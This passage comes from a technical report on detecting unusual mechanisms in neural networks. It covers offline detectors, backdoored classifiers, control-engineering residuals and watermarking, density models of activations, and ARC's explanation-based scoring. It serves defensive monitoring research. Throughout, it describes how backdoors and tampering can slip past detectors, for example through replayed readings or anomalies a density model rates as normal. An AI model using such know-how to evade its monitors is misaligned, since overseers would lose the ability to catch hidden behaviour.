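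Detecting anomalies using only p(x), the density of the trusted data, amounts to assuming that anomalies are equally likely everywhere in the region where normal data occur. Suppose the trusted data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 5% of the untrusted data are anomalies with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. A density detector ranks these anomalies as the most normal inputs because they lie near 0, where p(x) is highest. The ideal detector uses the ratio of untrusted to trusted density, which is 1.45 at 0 and about 0.95 far from it, so it ranks them as the most anomalous. No single anomaly looks unusual, but together they make the untrusted data denser around 0 than the trusted data.

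This is a form of positive-unlabelled learning, in which a classifier learns from labelled examples of one class (here the "positive" examples are the normal ones) and an unlabelled mixture of both. Many earlier algorithms estimated which unlabelled examples belonged to the other class, trained on those estimates and repeated the process, which made them sensitive to the first estimate. Others required the value of π. According to Blanchard and colleagues, unlabelled data usually bring only a slight theoretical gain when both classes have labelled examples, but here a detector needs them to approach the best possible performance for any kind of anomaly. Scott and Blanchard had already made this argument in *Novelty detection* (2009).

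The benefit shrinks when anomalies are rare. Suppose that, at a fixed false positive rate, the classifier's rate of missing untrusted examples is one percentage point above the best possible. If a fraction π of the untrusted data are anomalous, the rate of missed anomalies can be up to 1/π percentage points above its best value. That is 10 points if 10% of the untrusted data are anomalous. If only 1% are, it is 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

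The unlabelled data also give a lower bound on how common anomalies are. If a detector flags a share a of trusted data and a share b of untrusted data, then

π ≥ (b − a)/(1 − a).

For example, if a detector flags 1% of trusted inputs and 5% of untrusted inputs, then at least 4% of the untrusted inputs are anomalous, apart from sampling error. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no comparable upper bound exists without further assumptions, because anomalies can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from normal data. A developer can therefore use this method to show that a log contains anomalies, but not to show that it is free of them.

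If π is zero, the two distributions are identical and the classifier can do no better than chance. Blanchard and colleagues suggest adding a few artificial points to the untrusted data, spread evenly over the region where normal data occur. If there are no real anomalies, the classifier learns to separate normal data from these points, which makes it a density detector. If there are enough real anomalies, they outweigh the artificial points. With thousands of activations, however, nearly all evenly spread points would be far from any real example, so the classifier would learn little from them.

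### When normal data have changed

The derivation fails if the normal part of the untrusted data has a new density p′. The ratio becomes

u(x)/p(x) = (1 − π) · p′(x)/p(x) + π · q(x)/p(x),

and the first term rewards anything that has become more common, including harmless novelty.

Suppose one activation tracks how hard a question is and another responds to an unusual mechanism. Trusted inputs are centred on (0, 0). Of the untrusted inputs, 90% are normal but hard, centred on (3, 0), and 10% are easy but anomalous, centred on (0, 3). All the variances are 1. The ratio of untrusted to trusted density is 81 for a typical hard question and 9 for a typical anomaly, so the detector ranks the normal hard questions as more suspicious. More untrusted data would only make this ranking more certain. The developer would need trusted examples of hard questions, or a measurement that difficulty does not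 affect.

Testing whether π is zero is equivalent to the classical two-sample problem of deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. Any difference between the distributions counts, so a new camera or group of users can produce a significant result without any new mechanism.

### Offline results on quirky models

Johnston and colleagues tried three offline detectors on the quirky models, where a name in the prompt determines whether the model follows a correct or a faulty rule. They changed quantum entropy scoring because SPECTRE assumes that anomalies are rare and that no trusted data exist, whereas here anomalies were common and trusted data were available. Their version whitens the test data with the covariance of the trusted data, so it needs no robust estimate, and looks for directions in which the test data vary more than expected.

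The other two detectors use Gaussians to estimate densities. The likelihood-ratio detector fits one Gaussian to the trusted activations and another to the test activations, then compares each input's density under the two. The mixture detector starts from the same two Gaussians and estimates the probability that each test input belongs to one or the other. It then refits the Gaussians using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the results converge.

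Quantum entropy had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Mistral, the likelihood ratio averaged 0.828 and the mixture 0.778, both below the 0.846 of the local outlier factor (LOF), which didn't use the test data. Access to untrusted data therefore doesn't guarantee a better detector. Adding a second Gaussian doubles the number of Gaussian parameters to estimate, and the researchers had few examples relative to the number of activations.

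| Task | Mistral, LOF (online) | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, LOF (online) | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four arithmetic tasks, average | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.622 |
| City population | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.538 |
| Implication | 0.513 | 0.814 | 0.558 | 0.571 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.637 | 0.572 | 0.386 |
| Reviews | 0.658 | 0.975 | 0.488 | 0.789 |

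The clearest gains were on reviews, where online detectors did badly. Without the three tasks on which Llama never learned the second rule, its average rises to 0.904.

Part of quantum entropy's lead comes from combining layers. Averaged over single layers and nine Mistral tasks, its AUROC is 0.806, compared with 0.757 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.750 for the likelihood ratio. In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral, quantum entropy also averaged at most 0.840 on attribution features, well below its score on activations.

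The science questions are the closest real example of the problem with changed normal data. The balance of "true" and "false" answers was reversed between the trusted and test data, so the largest difference between them may have been the answer rather than the rule. The city-population task had an equally extreme change, but quantum entropy still separated the two rules perfectly on Mistral. A shift does less harm when it affects normal and anomalous test inputs equally and the mechanism also produces a strong signal of its own.

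Keenan and colleagues' offline detector computes the correlations between all pairs of trusted and test examples, then places the examples on a map where highly correlated ones tend to be close together. It scores each test example by its average distance from the ten nearest trusted ones. On backdoored image classifiers, this raised the average defence rating to 0.972, from 0.928 for the best online score. When only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, it raised the rating from 0.63 to 0.70.

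Those percentages describe the classifier's training data. The CIFAR-10 test data had 5,000 normal images and 4,500 with the trigger, so nearly half of the offline detector's data was anomalous. A log from a deployed system would probably contain far fewer anomalies. The offline score improved detection for only some kinds of unfamiliar images. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, it raised the AUROC from 0.904 to 0.939 on images very different from the training data, but lowered it from 0.865 to 0.852 on similar ones.

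### One anomaly or many

Offline detection works best when many anomalies share a mechanism. EleutherAI points out that the quirky models probably suit it for this reason, because Bob follows a single faulty rule in each task. If a system has more unusual mechanisms than the log has anomalies, each anomaly may be the only one of its kind. Keenan and colleagues also trained a language model with two backdoors. Each backdoor formed its own cluster on their map, but both had many examples.

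A rough calculation shows how many anomalies from the same mechanism a detector might need. Suppose a log has 10,000 inputs with 100 whitened activations each, and an unusual mechanism shifts the activations by 6 standard deviations in one direction. Because chance alone makes some directions vary more than others, the direction of greatest variance starts to line up with the anomalies only when they add more than about √(100/10,000) = 0.1 to the variance. Each anomaly adds about 36/10,000 = 0.0036, so it takes about 28 anomalies to reach 0.1. If 28 anomalies came from 28 mechanisms that each used a different direction, none of those directions would stand out.

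When an anomaly has occurred only once, nothing else in the log resembles it, so the detector has to rely on the anomaly's distance from trusted data, as an online detector does. In this example, a Mahalanobis detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch it about half the time.

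## What does fault detection in control engineering teach?

A detector can catch an anomaly that has occurred only once if the anomaly breaks a relation that always holds in normal operation. Control engineers have used such relations since the early 1970s to find faults in aircraft, reactors and chemical plants. The simpler method is to give every sensor a permitted range. But Chen (1995) explains in *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* that a harmless change in operating conditions can take a reading out of its range, and a single fault can push many readings out at once, which makes its source hard to find.

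Some aircraft carry several copies of a sensor and compare their readings, but the copies add cost and take up space. Chen credits Richard Beard's MIT thesis, *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization* (1971), with the idea of replacing duplicate hardware with equations that link different measurements. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) already covered both filters that respond to particular failures and statistical tests on a filter's prediction errors. The field is now called fault detection and isolation, where isolation means working out which component is at fault.

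### Two sensors and one equation

Suppose a pump adds u centimetres of water to a tank each minute, and a tenth of the water drains away. The level x then follows

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k).

With u = 5, the level settles at 50 cm. Two sensors measure it and give the readings y₁ and y₂. A residual is the difference between a measured value and the value that a known relation predicts for it. The tank has three useful ones:

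r₁(k+1) = y₁(k+1) − 0.9y₁(k) − u(k),

r₂(k+1) = y₂(k+1) − 0.9y₂(k) − u(k),

r₃(k) = y₁(k) − y₂(k).

The table shows how they react to several events. "2, then 0.2" means the residual is 2 in the first minute and 0.2 after that.

| Event | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator raises the pump rate from 5 to 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor 1 starts to read 2 cm too high | 2, then 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sensor 2 starts to read 2 cm too high | 0 | 2, then 0.2 | −2 |
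| The tank starts to leak 1 cm a minute | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| The pump delivers 1 cm a minute less than its setting | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Both sensors start to read 2 cm too high | 2, then 0.2 | 2, then 0.2 | 0 |

After the pump rate changes, the level rises towards 80 cm. A density model fitted to levels near 50 cm would raise an alarm, but the residuals stay at zero because the level still follows the equation.

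A leak changes the water itself, so the two sensors still agree and both r₁ and r₂ react. A fault in one sensor makes the sensors disagree and affects only that sensor's prediction. Engineers call residuals like r₁ and r₂ a structured residual set because each one reacts to some faults and not to others.

The leak and the weak pump have the same pattern, so an engineer cannot tell them apart from these measurements. Chen shows that, when the equations are known, engineers can always design residuals to isolate sensor faults, but they cannot always do so for faults in actuators such as pumps. The last row is also ambiguous, because a real inflow of 2 cm followed by an extra 0.2 cm a minute would produce exactly the same readings.

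The number of possible checks depends on how many more equations than unknowns there are. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) calls this surplus analytical redundancy. Over two consecutive minutes, the tank has two unknown levels and five equations, one for each of the four readings and one for the water, which leaves three independent checks.

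### Parity relations and observers

The three residuals are parity relations, which combine measurements so that the unknown state cancels out. In the simplest case, the readings are y = Cx + f, where f contains the sensor errors. The engineer chooses a matrix V with VC = 0, and then

r = Vy = VCx + Vf = Vf,

whatever the state x may be. For the two level sensors, C is a column of two ones, and V = (1, −1) gives r₃. Stacking readings from several moments gives relations such as r₁ that extend over time. Chen credits these to Mironovski in 1979 and, independently, to Chow and Willsky, while *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026) traces the parity method to a 1976 paper by Willsky.

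An observer is a simulation of the plant that measurements keep correcting. For the tank, it computes

x̂(k+1) = 0.9x̂(k) + u(k) + K[y₁(k) − x̂(k)],

and the residual is y₁ − x̂. If the simulation starts at the wrong level, its error shrinks by a factor of 0.9 − K each minute. With K = 0.9, the old estimate drops out of the formula and the residual equals r₁. With K = 0.1, recovery from a wrong start takes longer, but a lasting sensor error of 2 cm leaves a residual of 1 instead of 0.2.

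The match between r₁ and an observer extends beyond tanks. Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, that every residual built from parity relations has an observer with identical dynamics. They suggest designing the parity relation first, because that is simpler, and then running it as an observer.

A fault can persist after its residual has faded. If the tank had no drain, the 0.9 in its equation would be 1, and a sensor that started to read 2 cm too high would make r₁ equal 2 for one minute and 0 afterwards. Chen simulated an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller keeps upright, and found that a lasting fault in one of its three sensors produced only a brief residual. No choice of observer gain would have prevented this. A monitor that checked the residual only occasionally could miss such a fault.

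Real residuals are never exactly zero, because nobody can measure every disturbance. *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method* (2022) therefore applies statistical tests to its residuals, which come from the accelerating cavities of a large X-ray laser. The engineers preferred equations to a learned detector because they had a good model of the cavities, the equations did not require a large training set, and they wanted a method that would tolerate changes in operating point.

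### Cancelling a known kind of disturbance

Suppose two open tanks stand side by side, each with one sensor and each obeying the equation above. Rain adds the same unknown amount to both, so rain of 3 cm a minute gives residuals of (3, 3), while a leak of 1 cm a minute in the first tank gives (−1, 0). Subtracting the second residual from the first gives −1 for the leak and 0 for the rain, even if the rain is heavier than any on record.

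An unknown-input observer does this for larger systems. The plant is

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + Ed(k), y(k) = Cx(k),

where d is a disturbance of unknown size and E describes how it enters. The observer is

z(k+1) = Fz(k) + TBu(k) + Ky(k), x̂(k) = z(k) + Hy(k), with T = I − HC.

The engineer chooses H so that TE = 0, and chooses F and K so that the estimation error e = x − x̂ follows e(k+1) = Fe(k) and decays to zero. The disturbance d no longer appears in the error, so it cannot affect the residual. For the two tanks, E is a column of two ones, and one suitable T keeps only half the difference between the tanks. A suitable H exists only if CE has the same rank as E, which means the sensors must register each independent disturbance separately.

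The observer handles benign novelty by cancelling the effect of any kind of harmless change that an engineer has specified in advance, whatever its size. But it also cancels the effect of any fault that enters the system in the same way, such as equal leaks in both tanks, and it does nothing about harmless changes that nobody specified.

The single tank's r₃ shows both effects. It is the only residual left if the engineer wants to ignore every gain or loss of water, expected or not. ARC's two-sensor test for the vault had a similar aim, but it was also supposed to catch two sensors that are wrong by the same amount, which r₃ misses.

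Engineers seldom know E exactly. If wind drove 10% more rain into the first tank, 3 cm of rain would leave a residual of 0.3. According to Chen, most research on these observers assumed that E was known, which held back their use on real machines. The thesis develops ways to approximate E and tests them on a simulated jet engine. Sheikhi and colleagues describe another remedy for errors in the equations. Engineers record how far the residual strays from zero during fault-free operation, then choose the design that minimizes this deviation while keeping a minimum sensitivity to faults. Reducing false alarms in this way tends to increase missed faults.

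### Faults that leave no residual

Let z be the full record of commands and readings. Sheikhi and colleagues define the healthy set as every record consistent with the normal equations for some internal state and some disturbance. A fault is detectable only if it takes the record outside this set. Any residual is computed from z, so a fault whose record matches a healthy one gets the same residual, however well the engineer designed the detector. Each disturbance that engineers cancel enlarges the healthy set, so more faults can go undetected. For example, if the tank may gain or lose any amount of water, every record in which the two sensors agree is healthy.

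Someone could fool the fault detector the way the old recording fools the vault's camera, by playing back level readings from a day when the pump ran steadily at 5. The readings satisfy the equation, so all the residuals stay at zero even if the tank is emptying. One defence, called physical watermarking, is to add a small random signal to the commands and check for its trace in the readings.

For example, the defender could add w(k) to the pump rate, where w is +0.5 or −0.5 at random each minute. The monitor multiplies each w(k) by y₁(k+1) − 0.9y₁(k) − 5, the part of the next reading that the steady pump rate does not explain, and averages the products. The average is about 0.25 for live readings and about 0 for a recording, because the recording was made before the current signal existed. If the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, 100 minutes of readings separate the two cases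 by about 3.5 standard deviations. The added signal makes the water level slightly less steady. The check fails against anyone who can see the current signal and work out how the tank would respond to it.

Watermarking is related to active fault diagnosis, in which engineers choose inputs to expose a fault. Sheikhi and colleagues consider this especially useful when a fault's effects closely resemble those of normal disturbances, but finding the best inputs is often computationally intractable.

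### Wrong readings and changed processes

The table for the tank relied on the fact that a leak affects both sensors. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, apply similar reasoning to tables of data, using a graph of which variables cause which. Each variable j has a true value X*ⱼ, which depends on its causes and some noise Uⱼ, and a recorded value Xⱼ, which normally equals the true one. They define two kinds of anomaly:

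- **Mechanistic:** X*ⱼ = (1 − Zⱼ) fⱼ(causes, Uⱼ) + ZⱼOⱼ. When Zⱼ = 1, an outside value Oⱼ replaces the true value, and the variable's effects change with it.
- **Measurement:** Xⱼ = (1 − Wⱼ) X*ⱼ + WⱼOⱼ. When Wⱼ = 1, only the recorded value is wrong, and nothing else changes.

Suppose the tank's level determines its outflow, which is normally a tenth of the level. If the recorded level jumps from 50 to 70 and the outflow stays at 5, the level reading is probably wrong. If the outflow rises to 7, the water has probably risen. An unchanged outflow could also mean that the water rose while the drain became partly blocked, but that takes two faults. In Suhr and colleagues' simulated data, each kind of anomaly affects a given variable with a probability of about 0.35%, so a particular pair of independent faults is nearly 300 times rarer than a particular single fault.

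The method has no downstream values to check when a variable has no effects in the graph. If the outflow reads 7 while the level is 50, the meter may be wrong or the drain may have widened. Suhr and colleagues prove that no amount of data can distinguish the two explanations if both kinds of anomaly produce the same distribution of values. One can then estimate only the total probability of an anomaly at that variable.

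The CALI algorithm needs no trusted data. It predicts each variable from its causes using median regression, which is not very sensitive to outliers. It then looks for the set of anomalies that best explains each example, with a penalty for each additional anomaly. To test whether a variable was measured wrongly, it samples plausible true values and checks how well they fit the variable's effects. On a problem with three variables, CALI did almost as well as an exhaustive search and took 48 seconds instead of 1,191.

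In the main simulations, with 15 variables and anomalies in 10% of the examples, CALI located root causes better than the other methods when it had the true graph, and almost as well when it had to learn the graph. Further tests used real data with planted anomalies. All methods did badly on protein measurements from human cells, where the anomalies were weak. On data from a laboratory light tunnel with a known causal graph, CALI found between 87% and 90% of the causes of medium-strength anomalies, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

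These results depend heavily on the graph. Removing 20 links from the light tunnel's graph lowered the medium-strength result by 15 percentage points, and reversing 20 lowered it by 14. Adding 20 false links made almost no difference. When an algorithm learned the graph, only about one in nine of the links it proposed was correct.

Suhr and colleagues tested whether CALI could tell the two kinds of anomaly apart by comparing it with a simple rule that classifies an anomaly as a measurement error if none of the variable's direct effects looks unusual. CALI did better, especially on weak anomalies, but had no advantage on extreme ones. The comparison includes only anomalies whose source CALI had already located correctly.

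CALI was also run on 5,000 New York taxi trips. Its most confident findings included a measurement error, a trip of 9.4 miles in 12 seconds, and two mechanistic anomalies, both rides at the fixed $52 fare for John F. Kennedy airport, which does not depend on distance or time. Those fares are legitimate, so a mechanistic anomaly in this sense may be benign novelty.

Suhr and colleagues use "mechanistic anomaly" to mean a change in the process that generates the data, not in a model's computation. In the vault example, an unprecedented defence is a mechanistic anomaly by their definition because it changes how the diamond stays safe, while a faked camera image is a measurement anomaly. ARC's classification is nearly the reverse, since it wants a detector that accepts the defence and flags the faked image.

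Their model also assumes that recorded values affect nothing else. A controller that sets the pump according to sensor 1 breaks this assumption, because a wrong reading then changes the water. The tank's residuals can still work with such feedback because they use the actual pump command.

### Applying residuals to a neural network

Control engineers developed these methods for physical plants. Applying them to a network's activations is this report's analogy, not a result from the control literature. In some ways a network is easier to monitor than a plant such as a reactor, because developers have more access to its internals. They can read every activation without sensor noise, run the same input again, and change any internal value to see what follows.

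The analogy doesn't extend to the equations, because a leak violates the tank's equation, while a backdoor is part of the network working as built. A network's weights determine exactly how each layer follows from the one before for every input, including one that triggers a backdoor. If a developer computed a layer from the previous one and subtracted the result from the actual activations, the residual would always be zero.

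A useful residual for a network therefore needs relations that hold on trusted data but could fail elsewhere, such as the video predictor's correlation between "diamond present" and "camera shows diamond". A detector has to learn these relations from data, as detectors based on principal components do.

Engineers sometimes learn relations from data too. Sheikhi and colleagues explain that fault-free records suffice to find the parity relations of a linear system if the inputs varied enough. Suppose the tank's pump always ran at 5 and the level always stood at 50. The data would fit x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k) and x(k+1) = x(k) equally well. A detector that learned the second relation would raise an alarm as soon as someone changed the pump rate. Trusted data for a network can also vary too little, like the vault footage that never showed a new guard.

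A developer can vary a network's inputs, but still has to know which of the resulting outputs are normal. A developer can also add small random changes inside the network, as Keenan and colleagues' functional attribution does to the weights. Their method therefore resembles watermarking, and it needs no equations of normal operation.

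## Would a perfect density model of activations catch every unusual mechanism?

Detectors based on Gaussians, normalizing flows and autoencoders learn roughly where trusted activations lie. They miss some unusual mechanisms, perhaps only because their estimates are rough. A perfect density model would give the exact density of trusted activations at every point, even if their distribution is curved or clustered.

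There is a good argument that a perfect density model of activations would catch every unusual mechanism. Once training has fixed the weights, an input can affect the output only through the activations, so if a network handles two inputs by different computations, at least one activation must differ between them. If an unusual mechanism never operates on trusted data, every full set of activations it produces has zero density under the trusted distribution, and a detector that flags zero density will always catch it.

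But this detector also flags every harmless input that the trusted distribution leaves out, such as a new guard at the vault. A perfect density model of the inputs alone would raise the same alarms, so the activations add nothing. The argument also doesn't cover a mechanism that operates occasionally on trusted data, because it can produce high-density activations even if it is rare.

### The input density in other coordinates

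A network without random steps computes the same activations every time it receives the same input. Let r(x) be the full record of a run, which contains the input x, all the activations and the output. The record has many more numbers than x, but x determines them all, so the possible records form a thin surface in a much larger space. Where the record changes smoothly with x, its density per unit of surface is

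p(r(x)) = p(x) / √det(JᵀJ),

where J contains the derivatives of the record with respect to x. The denominator measures how much the network stretches a small patch of inputs. The density of the record is therefore the input density in other coordinates, adjusted for volume. Neither factor depends on which activations caused the output.

For example, suppose a network receives a number x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and returns the same number. It has four internal units:

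- s is 1 if x is above 0.999, and 0 otherwise.
- a = (1 − s)x carries the answer when s is 0.
- b = sx carries the answer when s is 1.
- g is 0 up to x = 0.2, rises steadily to 1 at x = 0.3, and then stays at 1.

The output is f = a + b + 0·g, so g has no effect on it. Between 0.2 and 0.3, g rises ten times as fast as x, a and f, so the density of the record is 1/√(1 + 1 + 1 + 10²) = 0.099. Everywhere else, three of the recorded numbers rise at the same rate and the rest stay constant, so the density is 1/√3 = 0.577.

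| Value of x | Share of inputs | Unit that carries the answer | Density of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.999 | 89.9% | a | 0.577 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 10% | a | 0.099 |
| 0.999 to 1 | 0.1% | b | 0.577 |

A detector that flags the 10% of inputs with the lowest density flags exactly those between 0.2 and 0.3. Values of g between 0 and 1 are rare but don't affect the answer, so all these alarms are false. The one input in 1,000 that uses b looks as normal as any other. The AUROC for detecting the use of b is 0.45, slightly worse than chance. More data would not help, because the density is already exact. Le Lan and Dinh showed that changing the coordinates could alter the ranking, but this would not provide the missing information.

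Suppose two networks each contain two units, a₁ and a₂, that always have the same activation. One network computes its output from a₁ and the other from a₂. Both networks produce the same activations for every input, so no density model of those activations can distinguish them. To find out which unit a network uses, a developer would have to read the weights, or change one unit and see whether the output changes.

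### One glider or two

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* examines in more detail how two gliders can imitate one. A glider consists of five live cells and moves one cell right and one cell down every four steps. Sensors A and B lie 25 cells apart along the glider's diagonal path, so a glider that passes A reaches B 100 steps later. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, A firing would be followed by B firing 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01% of steps.

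Scientists who see only the sensors' readings train a model to reproduce them. The model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of its cells alive, simulates 1,000 steps and outputs what each sensor would record. The task is to use the model to tell when a single glider caused both readings.

The whole history of the grid contains the answer, but its probability is a poor guide. The rules determine every later step, so a history is exactly as probable as its starting grid. For a grid of 10,000 cells with k alive at the start, that probability is

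0.1ᵏ × 0.9^(10,000 − k).

The probability of a history depends only on the number of live cells, and each extra one makes the history nine times less probable. A second glider puts five live cells in a block of nine that would otherwise contain 0.9 on average, so it adds about four. That is small compared with the standard deviation of the number of live cells in a random grid, which is 30. If we ignore the empty space that gliders need, a two-glider history is less probable than a one-glider history only about 54% of the time. Adding 100 live cells in one corner would lower a history's probability far more than adding a second glider, even if nothing from that corner ever reached a sensor.

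The Alignment Research Center instead starts from an explanation of why the pattern is common. If every cell were independent at every step, the sensors would be independent too, so the explanation must also account for gliders. The Center estimates that a glider appears in the starting grid with a probability of about 0.004% per cell, and that its path is usually clear. Under the rules, a glider with a clear path will trigger A and then B. The estimate is crude and gives less than half the true rate, but the explanation can be checked in a new case by looking at whether the glider's five cells appeared and whether anything got in their way. With two gliders, no single glider makes the whole journey, so the explanation does not apply.

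One could also remove every two-glider case from the trusted data and fit the density to the rest. A perfect model of that distribution would give two-glider histories a probability of zero. But to do so, it would have to determine whether one glider or two caused each pair of readings, which is the problem the detector was meant to solve.

The Fermat test for prime numbers has the same difficulty. If the trusted numbers are all the primes below some limit, a perfect model of their distribution gives zero probability to 561, a composite number that passes the test. But any program that computes this distribution exactly can also recognise primes. A model that learned from a sample of primes and smoothed over the gaps would probably rate 561 much like its neighbours 557 and 563, which are prime. The Alignment Research Center warns that if no efficient way to recognise tampering exists, understanding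 the model would not provide one. Assuming a perfect density model can hide this problem by treating the difficult computation as already done.

### Are coarse models better?

An imperfect density model can do better than a perfect one if its errors happen to assign higher density to inputs that are new but harmless. Suppose the trusted data for the small network contain no x above 0.999 and none between 0.6 and 0.7. A perfect density is zero in both ranges, so it would flag inputs between 0.6 and 0.7 even though the network handles them in the usual way.

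Now suppose we fit a Gaussian to a and b alone, adding 0.01 to each variance because b is always 0 on the trusted data. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 0.3 at x = 0.65 and about 102 for an input that uses b, compared with a maximum of 2.7 on the trusted data. The Gaussian therefore accepts the input in the harmless gap and flags the one that uses the new mechanism, as the developer wants.

The Gaussian succeeds because it treats points between trusted examples as normal and because the new mechanism has its own direction. If another unit were 1 only for inputs between 0.6 and 0.7, the Gaussian would flag those inputs too, even if that unit did not affect the output.

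Coarse models can also miss broken relations between activations. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a network whose first layer computes (x, h(x)), where h is a complicated function that is 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest. The next layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree, as they always do. A model too simple to represent h treats the stored result as a coin flip unrelated to x, so it estimates that the results will agree half the time. If an unusual mechanism changed the stored result, a detector based on this model would not flag the change, because the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability for every x.

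ARC proposed these models for a different purpose, to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic without having to find an input that makes it do so. The method starts with a distribution over inputs and approximates the distribution of activations at each layer in turn. For example, a catastrophe might require 20 features to be active together, each of which is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰, too low to detect with any practical number of samples. In the vault, even a skilled tamperer might slip up and get caught once in a trillion attempts. Developers could estimate that probability and train the system to reduce it.

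The simplest version represents each layer by a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance. Another represents activations as a sum of independent features, Σ aⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a feature's direction and aⱼ is how strongly the feature is active. Such models are usually fitted to be accurate on average, so they could leave out a "lethality" feature that rarely matters. At the time of the post, the methods in ARC's experiments had not outperformed methods that sample rare inputs more often and correct for this afterwards.

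The Alignment Research Center considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed for two reasons. It loses information about how the network computed each quantity, as in the example with h. Modelling all the layers together would keep that information but create a second problem. If the joint model allows only activations that some input could produce, it amounts to a distribution over inputs. If it also allows impossible combinations, it may predict failures in checks that the real network always passes.

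A distribution over inputs can be too restrictive for estimating risk. Suppose a function with N possible inputs is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on exactly one input and 0 on the rest, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A sensible estimate of its average is 1/(2N). But a model that must correspond to a distribution over real inputs can give an estimate above zero only by including an input where the function is 1. Nobody knows whether one exists, so the estimate will usually have to be zero. ARC therefore suggests recording properties such as averages and correlations, even if no single distribution has all of them.

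Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) follow this suggestion in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, using cumulant propagation on simple networks with random weights. The first two orders of cumulants are the averages and covariances, and higher orders describe how the activations depart from a Gaussian. For a network of width n with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, they prove that their best method can estimate the average output with a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², provided ε is small enough. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². In experiments on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method beat sampling across amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

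These results show that a coarse description of activations can be enough to predict a random network's average behaviour, but random weights contain no learned mechanisms, such as a backdoor. In an overview of the agenda, an ARC researcher argues that if a trained network's behaviour is far from such an estimate, some structure in its weights must be responsible, and including that structure in the estimator's input should correct the estimate. The researcher also acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this.

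### Which parts account for this output?

A method that works at the level of mechanisms asks how much of a particular output each part of an explanation accounts for. ARC's cautious procedure gives a worst-case answer, which can be written as a score. Suppose the k-th of N reasons produces a behaviour with probability pₖ on trusted data, and bad reasons have a total share of at most ε. A set S of reasons is "plausibly good" if

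Σ pₖ over S ≥ (1 − ε) × Σ pₖ over all N reasons.

For a new input x, let wₖ be the share of the behaviour that reason k accounts for. The score is

m(x) = the minimum of Σ wₖ over S, for all plausibly good sets S.

A low score means that some plausibly good set fails to explain the output. In the small network, a accounts for 99.9% of the answers and b for 0.1%. With ε = 0.2%, a alone is a plausibly good set. An input at 0.9995 uses b and scores 0, so it raises an alarm. An input at 0.25 scores 1 and raises no alarm, because the unusual value of g is not part of the reason for the answer. The method avoids both of the density model's errors, but only because the example came with a list of reasons and the share of answers each accounts for.

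The procedure can also raise false alarms on ordinary inputs. ARC imagines a behaviour with a billion equally important causes, such as a billion kinds of object permanence (the tendency of objects to stay where they are), and sets ε to one in a billion. A set of causes that omits any one of them is still plausibly good, so an ordinary input that relies on the omitted cause looks as suspicious as tampering.

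The same is true of every other cause, so the procedure flags all trusted inputs that depend on a single cause. Each plausibly good set leaves out at most a billionth of the trusted behaviour, but the procedure can use a different set for each input. A density detector cannot fail this way on trusted data, because its threshold fixes the share of trusted inputs it flags.

ARC considers this kind of false alarm manageable. A developer could prepare the trusted data carefully enough to justify a smaller ε. If ε were half a billionth, none of the billion causes could be left out. An AI system that makes plans could also choose them so that the reasons behind them occur about as often as in the trusted data.

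### How to divide an explanation

Choosing the parts is a harder problem. In the small network, one could split "a carries x to the output" into one reason for x between 0.6495 and 0.6505 and another for all other values. The first reason covers only 0.1% of inputs, so a plausibly good set can leave it out when ε is 0.2%. An input at 0.65 would then raise an alarm. One could make a similar split around any other input, so the procedure would flag every input.

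The Alignment Research Center describes this problem for gliders. For any event X that occurs in the new case but is rare in the trusted data, such as a particular arrangement of distant cells, the explanation "gliders travel from A to B" splits into one part for when X happens and another for when it does not. The second part alone still explains nearly all the trusted behaviour, but it does not explain the new case.

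ARC hopes the structure of explanations will rule out such splits. The argument that a glider moves along the diagonal never uses X, so one could say that it still applies when X is true. Another option is to find one explanation of the trusted behaviour and consider only subsets of its steps. If none of the steps use X, no subset can depend on it. ARC says that choosing parts should be like picking terms from a sum rather than training a classifier that can single out any case.

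Even with sensible parts, the procedure may flag a real glider because it came from an unusual source. A glider gun, for example, is a pattern that keeps producing gliders, each of which travels from A to B. But an explanation of the trusted data may include the fact that gliders form at random in the starting grid, and the gun's gliders don't form that way. ARC calls the alarm appropriate for an anomaly detector, but the scientists wanted a glider detector. ARC's two-sensor proposal, which looks for the latest common cause of both readings, is meant to solve this problem.

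Some cases depend on where the threshold is set. A glider might hit one piece of debris, start to fall apart and then recover after hitting another. ARC thinks this would probably not count as a glider, unless such collisions were common enough in the trusted data.

### What has no definition yet

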